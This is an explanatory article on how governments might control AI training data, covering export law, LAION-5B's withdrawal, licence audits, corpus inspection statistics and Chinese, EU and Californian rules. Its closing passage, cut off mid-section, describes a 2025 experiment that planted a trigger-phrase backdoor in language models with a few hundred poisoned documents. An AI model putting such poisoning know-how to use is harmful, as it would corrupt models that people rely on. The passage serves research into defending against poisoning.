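# Controlling AI training data: why broad corpora are hard to monitor and specialised datasets are easier

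## What would it mean to control a training dataset?

Training data is the material a machine-learning system learns from, such as text, images, sound, laboratory measurements or worked examples. During training, a program processes this material and adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, to bring the model's outputs closer to the patterns in the data. Data is one of the main inputs to an AI system, along with computing hardware and algorithms. A government that wants to limit who can build certain systems can try to restrict any of these inputs, or the finished model. States already restrict some datasets for military reasons. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would extend restrictions to measurements of dangerous pathogens and to the training material that AI developers buy from specialist vendors.

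Controlling a dataset, as the term is used here, means making a legal rule about who may hold it, move it or train on it, and having some way to find out whether people obey. Finding out is the hard part, because anyone who holds a file can copy it very easily and the original stays in place, so the victim of a theft may find nothing missing. This matters far more for some datasets than for others.

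### Three kinds of training data

Developers train general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. The first and largest stage, pre-training, uses a general corpus, a very large, mixed collection of text, images or code, mostly from the public web. Developers often draw on the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages and gives the copies away. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes 2.14 billion pages collected from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks. Uncompressed, the pages take up 360 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). The plain text alone, compressed, takes up less than six tebibytes and would fit on one large hard drive.

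A specialised dataset serves one narrow task or field. It comes from instruments, laboratories or experts who label examples by hand, and it is usually far smaller than a broad corpus. For example, *ONCship* (Cao, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) compares seven collections of underwater sound for training ship-recognition models. The smallest, from the waters near Vigo in Spain, holds 2.8 hours of audio, and the largest, the paper's own, holds 4,521 hours. According to *UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout, Hoogs and Parham, 2026), labelled sets in this field tend to be small because underwater recordings are hard to obtain and curate.

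Commissioned training data is built by a vendor to an AI developer's order. It includes model answers by experts, graded tasks, and simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise. Developers use it mainly in post-training, the later stages that give a model particular skills and behaviour. It consists of individual examples or tasks that people are paid to create. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, the first step of post-training used only about 13,000 prompts with example answers, and the company hired about 40 contractors to do the writing and grading.

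### From a web crawl to a submarine recording

Datasets range from general to specialised. A web crawl is at the general end because it covers almost every subject and has no single purpose. A navy's collection of submarine sonar recordings, with each clip labelled by class of vessel, speed and perhaps the individual boat, would be at the specialised end because it has one obvious use.

Much data falls between the two. Ocean Networks Canada, a University of Victoria observatory, keeps underwater microphones (hydrophones) off the coast of British Columbia. Anyone may use most of its data under an open licence, and can browse or download it without logging in (Owens, Abeysirigunawardena and colleagues, 2022, *The Oceans 2.0/3.0 Data Management and Archival System*). The hydrophones pick up whales and weather as well as ships, and scientists of many kinds use the archive.

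Cao and colleagues, at a university in Xi'an, China, started with 20,000 hours of these recordings. They matched most of the stations' audio with the identity and position signals that ships broadcast by radio, then discarded what they did not need. This left 4,521 hours, labelled with 22 types of vessel. The models they trained to recognise individual ships identified the right one on the first guess more than 53% of the time, and included it in their top five guesses almost 69% of the time. The ships were tugs, cargo ships and similar vessels, but telling individual ships apart by sound plainly has naval uses, and the original recordings were free to download.

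Selecting and labelling the recordings moved them along the scale. Kolja Brockmann, who studies dual-use and arms trade controls at the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, argues more generally that as people structure, label and package raw data, the result increasingly reflects what they want the trained model to do. A labelled set can therefore give a regulator a basis for control that the raw recordings did not. That may come too late, though, because in this case the labelling took place in China, on data that had already left Canada lawfully.

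A dataset's place on the scale is also a poor guide to how developers use it, because they can combine broad and specialised data in one training run. Cao and colleagues pre-trained one of their models on ship noise together with AudioSet, a broad collection of everyday sounds.

Submarines are mostly missing from the open archive because the military intervenes before publication. Juniper (2017), in *visualization and annotation of open access and confidential passive acoustic monitoring data*, described how military computers on shore divert the live hydrophone streams during nearby naval exercises so that staff can review and redact them before release. The diversions could last from hours to days, a few times a month, according to Defense One's *The Navy Is Tracking Some Strange Sounds Coming from the Ocean* (2014). The military withheld the engine and propeller sounds peculiar to naval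 ships. It also sometimes diverted the data when it had nothing to hide, so that nobody could infer an exercise from a gap in the record. In effect, this controls training data, although its purpose was to hide ships, and it works because a single organisation owns the cable. Such secrecy also affects research. *SCTD 3.0* (2026), which presents a public set of sonar images, lists military sensitivity among the reasons why such sets have grown so slowly, along with the cost of surveys at sea and the difficulty of labelling.

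### How an export control works

Once data is no longer physically secured, governments' main legal tool for limiting its spread abroad is the export control, which prohibits sending items, software or information to certain countries or users without a government licence.

A control list identifies the items that need a licence, usually by technical specification. The European Union's list covers "dual-use" items, which have both civil and military uses, in ten broad categories ranging from nuclear materials to sensors and marine equipment. Training data has no category of its own. If it meets fairly demanding legal tests, it can come under a list as "software" or as "technology", the legal term for information needed to develop, produce or use a listed product.

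To get a licence, an exporter in the EU must give the national authority complete information on the end user, destination and intended use. The exporter must then keep detailed records for five years. EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, the official summary of the law, describes several kinds of licence. The narrowest lets one exporter supply one end user outside the EU for up to two years.

An end-use control, or catch-all, applies to items that are not on the list. In the EU, an unlisted item needs a licence if it is meant for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An ordinary set of aerial photographs could need a licence because of who is buying it and why.

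An intangible transfer is an export in which no goods cross a border. The EU's definition of export, as reproduced by EU Monitor, includes transmitting software or technology by telephone, email or any other electronic means. American law has a similar rule. *§ 734.13 Export*, a regulation of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology can be released through a conversation, or through letting the person inspect an item if the inspection reveals the technology.

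Under US export law, an American laboratory that shows controlled sensor data to a visiting foreign engineer has exported the data to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even if no file leaves the building. BIS's *deemed exports faqs* state that the laboratory needs a licence if sending the same technology to that country would require one, unless an exception applies. The rule does not cover permanent residents of the United States, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*.

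Finally, most export-control systems exempt material in the public domain. The American version, in BIS's *Part 734*, exempts unclassified technology and software that the public can obtain without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting something on an open website is one way to meet that condition. Narrow exceptions cover some encryption software and files that let a machine make a gun. For a dataset built from public web pages, the exemption largely determines whether export controls apply, before anyone checks a control list.

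### Four tasks that "control" runs together

Export law was built around things that move from a seller to a buyer. Controlling training data requires more than that. It involves four separate tasks, and a government can succeed at one and fail completely at the next.

Defining the dataset means deciding which files the rule covers. One sentence would be enough to define the navy's submarine recordings. It is hard to see how one could define "the parts of the web that teach a model to write malicious software", since the same pages teach programming. The boundary is unclear even under existing law. Brockmann reports that many states do not know how to apply the international standards to training data.

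Monitoring means knowing who holds the data and where it goes. Customs officers can open a crate of machine parts, but datasets almost always travel over a network, where the authorities cannot see them. Brockmann notes that enforcement then depends on special procedures such as audits with digital forensics, and that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters. In practice the state relies heavily on exporters' own records, which are more useful for detecting accidental violations than deliberate ones.

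Verifying means establishing whether a particular dataset was used to train a particular model. Export control barely addresses this, because it licenses transfers, and a developer who trains domestically on data it already holds transfers nothing. But if a developer has obtained an illegal copy, the finished model may be the only evidence an inspector can examine. A reliable test of the model would also make up for weak monitoring, since a developer who expected to be caught would have less reason to acquire the copy.

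Punishment requires a culprit whom a court can reach and enough proof to satisfy the court. Customs officers can take a smuggled machine away from its new owner, but a fine for leaking a dataset does not bring back the copies. Such a fine is therefore useful almost entirely as a deterrent.

### Five questions to put to any dataset

Whether those tasks are feasible depends on five properties of the data. The first is whether a rule can describe it precisely; if not, exporters cannot comply and courts cannot convict. The second is how many people hold it, since a regulator can audit ten laboratories but hardly ten million downloaders. The third is whether it has been published, which usually removes both the legal and the practical basis for a control. The fourth is how hard it is to replace, since even a perfectly guarded dataset gives little protection if a rival can make an equivalent in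 a month. The fifth is whether its use leaves a trace in the model, the developer's records or a seller's accounts.

The answers for three of the datasets above look like this, with the submarine recordings again an imagined case.

| Question | Common Crawl's August 2026 archive | ONCship's ship recordings | A navy's labelled submarine recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a rule describe it precisely? | This one archive, yes; every similar copy of the web, no | Yes | Yes |
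| Do few people hold it? | No | No: anyone can download the source audio | Yes |
| Is it unpublished? | No | No | Yes |
| Is it hard to replace? | No: a new crawl takes about two weeks | No: other teams have built similar sets from the same archive | Yes, for anyone without hydrophones near the submarines |
| Does its use leave a trace? | Very little: the same pages circulate in many other collections | Little: the same source audio appears in other sets | Possibly: a model that recognises a secret class of submarine would invite questions |

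ONCship, in the middle column, gets only one clear yes, even though it is as specialised as a dataset can reasonably be. Specialisation makes a dataset easier to describe but doesn't make it scarce. Cao and colleagues list three earlier datasets from the same Canadian archive, and one of them, UniqueShip, contains 3,437 hours.

Policy analysts distinguished between kinds of data well before the current proposals. Carrick Flynn wrote *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which advises on technology and national security. The paper, published in February 2020, recommended that the United States place no new export controls on datasets without military use, because such controls would probably fail and would hurt American companies and research. In Flynn's view, militarily sensitive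 datasets were useful targets, but existing rules already covered them. Flynn divides data by its purpose, whereas the five questions are about whether anyone could keep hold of it, and the two tests can give different results. A laboratory's unpublished measurements of how a virus spreads between cells, made for vaccine research, have no military purpose but might still get a yes to all five questions.

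## Why are broad training corpora so hard to restrict?

Almost every entry for the web archive in the table above is "no", and any other broad corpus would do about as badly. The first reason is that a state that wants to keep text from a rival has to act before the text becomes public, and most of the web became public years ago. Three of the best-known text corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, all come from Common Crawl. People have downloaded each between 100,000 and more than a million times, according to *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024). C4 dates from a crawl of April 2019, and nobody keeps a list of who has it. Most of the text in these corpora also falls under the public-domain exemption.

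Deleting the original page doesn't get rid of the text, because websites copy one another. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested this on FineWeb-Edu, another corpus drawn from Common Crawl. They removed every document from sites that, as of January 2025, blocked AI developers' crawlers in robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors should not access. The share of documents containing a long passage identical to one on a New York Times page fell from 0.354% to 0.267%. Many of the remaining matches were there because other sites had republished the articles.

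Even when text really is removed from a corpus, the model may perform just as well, because other sources contain similar information. Fan and colleagues trained one small model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one, which was 8% smaller. The two models' average scores on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning were about the same, at 42.5% for the first and 42.8% for the second. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, roughly another 4% of the text, the average was 42.6%. The model did no worse even on questions about recent events and politics, where news articles ought to matter most.

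The models had only 1.5 billion weights, though. On one of the ten tests, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%, both scored 32%, and models this weak may not show a loss that would appear in larger ones. The experiment also removed at most about an eighth of the text, which is far from a ban. Even so, the filtered model was worse at facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and at resisting false claims. In a separate experiment, restoring the blocked medical sites late in training improved medical knowledge. While general knowledge is easy to replace from other sources, specialist knowledge is harder to replace.

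### Sixty terabytes and a data centre

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In English a token averages about four characters, and each character takes up one byte, so a corpus of 15 trillion tokens comes to

15 trillion × 4 bytes = 60 trillion bytes, or 60 terabytes.

The whole corpus would fit on three 20-terabyte hard drives. Sending it over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, which a university or a medium-sized company might have, would take about 13 hours, and the recipient's copy would be as good as the original.

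Training on it is another matter. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For a model with 400 billion weights, that makes

6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice. At that rate, the training run would take one chip more than 2,800 years, or a cluster of 20,000 chips about 52 days. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate that such a cluster would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. An inspector might miss three hard drives of training data in a rucksack, but could hardly overlook a building that uses as much electricity as a town.

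### Comparing data with chips

Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, use this contrast to argue that governments can control computing hardware more easily than the other inputs to AI. They rate each input on four properties. Their ratings for chips and data are as follows.

| Property | Chips | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability: can outsiders see who has it? | High | Low |
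| Excludability: can its holder keep others from using it? | High | Medium |
| Quantifiability: can an inspector measure it? | High | Medium |
| Supply chain concentration: do only a few firms make it? | High | Low |

The widest gaps are in the first and last rows. Anyone with a crawler can gather web text. But one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

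Excludability depends on what economists call rivalry. A chip is a rival good because the capacity one person is using for a calculation is unavailable to anyone else. Data is non-rival, so a million people can train on the same file without interfering with each other. A corpus can be measured exactly in bytes, but its size gives little idea of what a model will learn from it.

The "medium" rating for excludability averages two very different cases. Sastry and colleagues explain that an owner can keep data private until publication but has little control over it afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates the two cases more clearly, classing a company's own business data as excludable and the excludability of AI training corpora as "variable". A corpus of public web pages belongs near the bottom of that range.

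Controls on chips also have weaknesses. Sastry and colleagues concede that a state could put a data centre underground, and that inspectors could find one without learning what it is running. Buyers can also look for substitutes. Flynn recalls that when American controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for China's TaihuLight supercomputer, Chinese engineers used a domestic design, and the machine soon became the fastest in the world. Flynn therefore preferred to restrict chipmaking equipment. Restricting equipment would not work for web text, because people can collect it with an ordinary computer and an internet connection.

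*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that small models trained on large or very good datasets can match bigger ones, so rules based on model size will miss some of the risk. If that is right, it is a reason to focus on data, but it doesn't make a broad corpus any easier to restrict. The argument works best for small, high-quality datasets, which somebody has to make and might be able to guard.

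### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

One broad dataset had to be withdrawn, and the conditions for withdrawing it were close to ideal. LAION-5B was a public list of more than 5.85 billion links to images, each with a caption. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, built it from Common Crawl. The list contained no images, so users downloaded them from the links. Stable Diffusion, one of the leading image generators, was trained on it.

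In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse, published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a report on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The investigators compared hashes (digital fingerprints) of images in a training dataset with databases of known abuse images, so that they did not have to look at any. They found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

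LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023, together with an older and smaller one. In its notice, *Safety Review for LAION 5B*, LAION (2023) acknowledged that European data-protection law required such material to be deleted immediately. It also urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. LAION later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist one day before they came out, although Stanford had known for weeks or months.

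LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. According to *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024), the organisation checked its records against about 16 million hashes from two child-protection bodies, the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Stanford, and tens of millions of others that its filters marked as doubtful. About 5.5 billion pairs of links and captions remained. Users now have to state their affiliation and accept conditions before they can download the list.

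Meanwhile, holders of the old dataset still had their copies. LAION could offer them a way to clean these by comparing the old list of links with the new one and deleting any that no longer appeared. The comparison doesn't reveal which links were illegal, because those few thousand are mixed in with millions of harmless ones that were also removed. But using the method was voluntary, and LAION couldn't check who had done so. Eight months after the takedown, it was still urging laboratories that used the old version to switch.

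Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* identifies the underlying problem, which is that no central authority hosts the actual data in an open dataset of this kind. Finished models raise the same difficulty. The Stanford report recommended that developers stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. The company Runway later removed one of these models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The removal ended downloads from Runway's page but did not affect copies that people already had.

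Removing the images from the web worked better. Because LAION-5B held only links, taking an image down disabled its link in every copy of the dataset. LAION estimates that 1,228 of the 2,236 links were already dead when Thiel's report came out. But anyone who had downloaded the images earlier still had them. This approach also requires material so plainly criminal that charities and police forces search for it and web hosts remove it on request, which nobody will do for programming tutorials or chemistry textbooks.

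### Lost and mistaken licences

LAION at least knew what it had released and where the data came from. Judging by their copyright licences, most datasets have much poorer records. A licence sets out what others may do with a dataset, and some licences require people who adapt the data to pass on the same terms. Licences are therefore a fair test of whether a restriction still applies when data passes from one person to another.

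The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning researchers and lawyers, has audited these records twice. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets back to their creators. Three popular hosting and catalogue sites each listed no licence for 69% to 72% of them. The auditors searched papers and code repositories and reduced this share to about 30%. The licences that the sites did list were often wrong. The listed terms were more permissive than the actual terms for 29% of the datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. Contributors had apparently often mistaken a project's software licence for its data licence.

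The second audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), compared the licences of 3,916 datasets with the terms of their sources. Measured in tokens, only 21% of the text had a licence that ruled out commercial use, but 99.8% of it drew on at least one source that restricted such use. Anyone who checks only a dataset's licence will therefore miss most of the restrictions on its contents.

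In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) at Queen's University in Canada reconstructed 232,270 chains running from a dataset through a model to a finished application. In 62.3% of them, at least one link had no declared licence. Permissive licences, which impose few conditions, survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while each type of licence with stronger conditions survived less than 7% of the time. StarCoder, a model for writing software, came with a licence that restricts certain uses. Of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence, 314 had dropped those restrictions.

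These figures cover popular models whose makers disclose their training data. The study also tracked labels, and a missing label does not prove that anyone broke the law. Exporters would presumably take more care over a rule backed by prison sentences than over a copyright notice. Still, a regulator tracing a broad corpus would have to start from records like these, and only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets.

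Courts can act against data holders they can identify. Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, circulated under a permissive software licence until a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. By then, several developers, including Anthropic, had trained on it. An American court later held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, as Jewitt and colleagues recount. The plaintiffs in that case could name and sue a large American company, but an anonymous downloader abroad runs no comparable risk. Sastry and colleagues worry that rules on information may hold back law-abiding domestic developers while foreign or criminal ones carry on.

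### Flynn's case against controls

In a 2020 brief, Flynn observes that American companies give away their general-purpose AI software for commercial reasons: outsiders improve it for free, new employees arrive already knowing it, and it helps sell related products. A company that wants its work to spread will not spend money on stopping copies, so a government would have to enforce a control without the owner's help. Flynn notes that piracy is common even with expensive software whose owners fight it.

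The rule would do much of its damage to the country that imposed it. Flynn pictures American researchers posting encyclopaedias to one another while the rest of the world reads Wikipedia. Compliance costs would hurt small firms and start-ups most, at a time when China was planning to subsidise its own industry with billions of dollars. The deemed-export rule would add to the damage, because if ordinary research data needed a licence, employers might have to keep many immigrant workers away from their own projects. Immigrants made up more than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers. Researchers who believed in open publication would resent the restrictions and could stop cooperating with the government on matters where it needed them more.

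The benefit of restricting a broad corpus is small compared with these drawbacks, because nearly all uses of the corpus are harmless. The pages that might help a weapons programme sit among billions that help people to translate, search or write software. Separating them would require inspecting the content reliably, which is itself a hard problem.

Most of Flynn's evidence concerns software, with only a short extension to datasets. The brief also describes AI as it was in early 2020, when a trained system usually served one narrow purpose and the scarce ingredient was a large set of hand-labelled examples. Developers have since built models with very broad abilities from general text, so a working control on such text would achieve much more than Flynn had reason to think. That strengthens the case for wanting a control but doesn't resolve the practical objections.

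### Closed websites and private data

Two developments since 2020 might seem to weaken those objections. The first is that website owners have begun to block AI crawlers. Longpre and colleagues found that in mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma came from sites whose robots.txt files fully barred at least one of the main AI or archiving crawlers. By April 2024 the share was 5% to 7% overall, and 20% to 33% among the largest and best-maintained sites. About terms of service, the study found that when these were counted along with robots.txt, 45% of C4 came from sites that restricted crawling.

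Site owners' barriers against crawlers are weak. A robots.txt file has no legal force of its own, and most crawlers ignore terms of service, although a site owner may be able to sue over them. Owners also block some developers more than others. Among the largest sites in C4, they had barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of the tokens and Meta's from only 4.1%, so a lesser-known developer may be able to crawl sites that block a famous one. Above all, a new block does not affect copies already made. C4 still holds what Common Crawl collected in 2019, whatever the sites have decided since. Some developers voluntarily honour later refusals. *Apertus* (2025), a paper on an open language model, describes how the model's developers removed sites that had since opted out from existing web corpora.

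Closing off websites therefore mainly affects new material. Anyone who wants this year's news in bulk may increasingly have to pay for it or take it against the owner's wishes. For general knowledge, the experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that the rest of the web, which is older and more open, is enough.

Developers also increasingly rely on data that was never public. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) dates the change to late 2024, when reasoning models and machine-generated training data began to make post-training a more important and expensive stage. Developers buy data from vendors as well. Outsiders can't easily tell how large the private share has become, because most leading companies do not publish what they train on.

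For private data, the incentives Flynn discusses favour regulators. *Non-Rival Data as Rival Products* (2025) reviews economic research showing that firms tend to hoard their data, even where wide sharing would benefit society, because they fear that rivals will use it against them. Sellers have a similar motive to limit access, since early buyers will pay less if they suspect that others will get the same data later. Such owners already want to know who has a copy. Flynn made the same distinction for specialised software, whose makers profit by limiting its spread, and thought controls on it would be easier to enforce.

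Private data can be easy to replace, particularly when a model generated it. In the Data Provenance Initiative's second audit, Longpre and colleagues found that machine-generated text had grown from less than 0.1% of the volume of encyclopaedia text in 2020 to 10% in 2024. OpenAI's models were the main source, even though the company's terms forbid customers from using the output to develop competing models. The datasets were free to download from public websites.

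## Can an inspector tell what is in a very large corpus?

A government that cannot keep a broad corpus out of circulation might still want to know what a developer is about to train on. Suppose the developer cooperates fully and gives an inspector every file before training starts. (Checking that the developer then trains on exactly those files is a separate problem, which calls for tests on the finished model.) The inspector still could not read the whole collection. At one page a minute, the 2.14 billion pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive would take one person nearly 18,000 years of full-time work.

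An inspector can estimate in a few days what share of a very large corpus is pornography. It is far harder to find out whether the corpus contains one particular set of instructions for making a poison, which is the kind of question that matters for many security purposes.

### Reading a random sample

The simplest method is to draw documents at random and read them. If unwanted items make up a share p of the corpus, a single draw misses them with probability 1 − p, and n draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

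1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An inspector who draws 4,000 documents, the number in China's official guidance, has about a 0.4% chance (1 − 0.999999⁴⁰⁰⁰) of finding an item that makes up one document in a million. For a 95% chance, the inspector needs n draws such that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the item's share of the corpus. The required n is roughly 3/p, or about three million draws here. At a minute each, they would take 25 years of full-time work.

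| Share of the corpus | Chance of finding at least one in 4,000 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4% | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.4% | 3 million |

The size of the corpus does not appear in the formula. A sample of 4,000 measures a common problem as well in a billion documents as in a million, which is why opinion polls work in large countries. But if 4,000 draws turn up no bad pages, the inspector can be 95% confident only that the share of bad pages is below about 0.075%. The August crawl could still contain up to 1.6 million of them.

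All this assumes that the reader recognises a bad document on sight, which is reasonable for pornography but less so for a page of biochemistry or computer code.

### Keywords and classifiers

Software can go through every document instead of a sample. Keyword search needs the least computing power, but it matches words rather than meanings. A search for a toxin's name will pick up news reports, detective novels and safety leaflets, and will miss a recipe that uses a code name or another language. It works best when the inspector knows exactly what to look for. Hash matching, which investigators used on LAION-5B, is the extreme case. It rarely flags the wrong image, but it can only find images that somebody has already catalogued.

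A classifier is a model that sorts documents into categories, usually after training on examples that people have labelled. It can recognise a prohibited subject in unfamiliar words, but it makes mistakes, and in a very large corpus even a small error rate produces many of them. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, of which 1,000 are prohibited, and the classifier catches 99% of the prohibited documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. These rates are invented, and they are generous to the classifier.

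- It flags 990 of the 1,000 prohibited documents and misses ten.
- It also flags about a million harmless documents.
- So only about one flagged document in 1,000 is really prohibited.

A developer cleaning a corpus can tolerate this. Deleting everything the classifier flagged removes 0.1% of the text, and Fan and colleagues removed 8% of theirs without lowering the average test score. Nobody has to examine the deleted documents or justify their removal. The developer could even set the classifier to flag ten times as many, in the hope of catching some of the last ten. However, false alarms cluster around the forbidden subject, so a filter for poison recipes will also delete a good deal of ordinary toxicology.

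An inspector who wants to accuse the developer of breaking a rule, however, has to read the flagged documents, because a flag alone doesn't prove a violation. Establishing how many violations there were would mean reading all of them, which would take about eight years of full-time work. Proving a single violation is much easier, because the classifier has raised the concentration of prohibited material from one in a million to one in 1,000. Reading about 3,000 randomly chosen flagged documents would take little more than a week and give a 95% chance of finding a real case.

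Software and human readers together are therefore far more effective than either alone, as long as the classifier is this good and prohibited documents are not too rare. If the corpus contained ten prohibited documents instead of 1,000, the inspector would have to read about 300,000 flagged documents for the same chance of finding one. Someone who knows which classifier is used can also keep rewriting a prohibited document until it is no longer flagged.

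### China's pass marks

China has gone furthest in turning these methods into official tests. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which sets out how companies should assess a service before they register it with the authorities. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China followed with a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025.

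Under both, a company must sample each source before collecting from it, and again afterwards. A source can be a website, a vendor or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use that source. It must then filter everything that remains. Two tests of the result follow:

- People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
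- Software using keywords and classifiers checks at least 10% of the whole corpus, and at least 98% must be acceptable.

The 2025 version applies both tests separately to text, images, audio and video. It puts the tests in an appendix marked "for reference", together with a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries that companies should update every week.

The reading test is a sound measure of general quality. A sample of 4,000 items estimates a share of around 4% to within about 0.6 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. But a company passes with up to 160 bad items in the sample, which is 4%. If 4% of the August crawl were bad, it would contain about 86 million bad pages.

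The software test covers far more pages. If one page in a million of that crawl were prohibited, a 10% sample would contain about 214 prohibited pages. Even if the software recognised every one, they would make no visible difference to a pass rate calculated over 214 million pages. An inspector looking for rare items would have to ignore the pass rate and read the pages the software flagged.

These tests suit the rules' main purpose of controlling what chatbots tell the Chinese public. The list of risks begins with inciting subversion and also includes discrimination, copyright infringement and privacy violations. It has no separate category for knowledge of weapons, although TC260 tells companies to pay attention to the danger that AI could help make biological or chemical weapons. Some of the listed risks are also hard to judge by reading; for example, a page rarely shows whether it infringes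 copyright.

Checks on records may be more useful for controlling data. Under the 2025 standard, assessors pick at least 1,000 items from the material a company has collected itself and look for a record of when and where the company got each one. They also check at least 10% of its data purchases for a valid contract and the seller's assurances about where the data came from. An assessor can do this without understanding the content, and one bad source may account for millions of documents.

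Much depends on who checks the corpus. The 2024 document lets a company assess itself if its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance sign the report. In the introduction to its translation of the 2025 standard, CSET doubts that the stricter parts can be enforced, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### Public summaries in Europe and California

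The European Union and California require developers to describe their training data publicly, but neither sets a standard that the contents must meet. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the minimum that the summary must include. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, providers must list the websites that supplied the most data. Slaughter and May's *Just in time* notes that they can say less about data they have licensed. They must publish the summary by the time the model reaches the EU market.

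For the first year the Commission could not enforce this. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they dealt with cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Spanish blog TIC's en la Web says in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that there were more than 30 recipients and that the copyright questions went especially to companies that had published no summary.

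Even a complete and honest summary would omit most of what a security inspector wants to know. It names websites but not pages, so nobody could use it to check whether a particular document was in the corpus, and it can leave out the sites that supplied the least data. Because the summary can give less detail about licensed data, the public also learns least about private collections, where scarce and specialised material is most likely to be.

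California's law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the law's twelve disclosure topics. Developers must give the sources or owners of their datasets, the kinds of data and roughly how much there is. They must also say whether they bought or licensed any of it, whether it includes personal information or copyrighted material, when they collected it, and whether they used synthetic (machine-generated) data. The law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. It exempts military and national-security systems that only a federal body can use. It sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under its general law on unfair competition.

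In practice, the disclosures have been broad. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems under headings such as public material, data from partners, and information from users and human trainers. A reader could not tell from these headings whether a particular dataset was included.

Even so, Elon Musk's company xAI is trying to have the law struck down, arguing that it compels speech and exposes trade secrets. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement against xAI while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so the duty to disclose still applies. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. If so, public disclosure would work against a government that wanted to keep a dataset scarce, and a confidential report to a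 regulator would suit it better.

### How much harm can 250 documents do?

Missing a few rare documents can matter, because a few documents are enough to cause at least one kind of change in a model. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the largest experiment so far on poisoning, the practice of slipping harmful documents into training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. In this case, the behaviour was producing gibberish.

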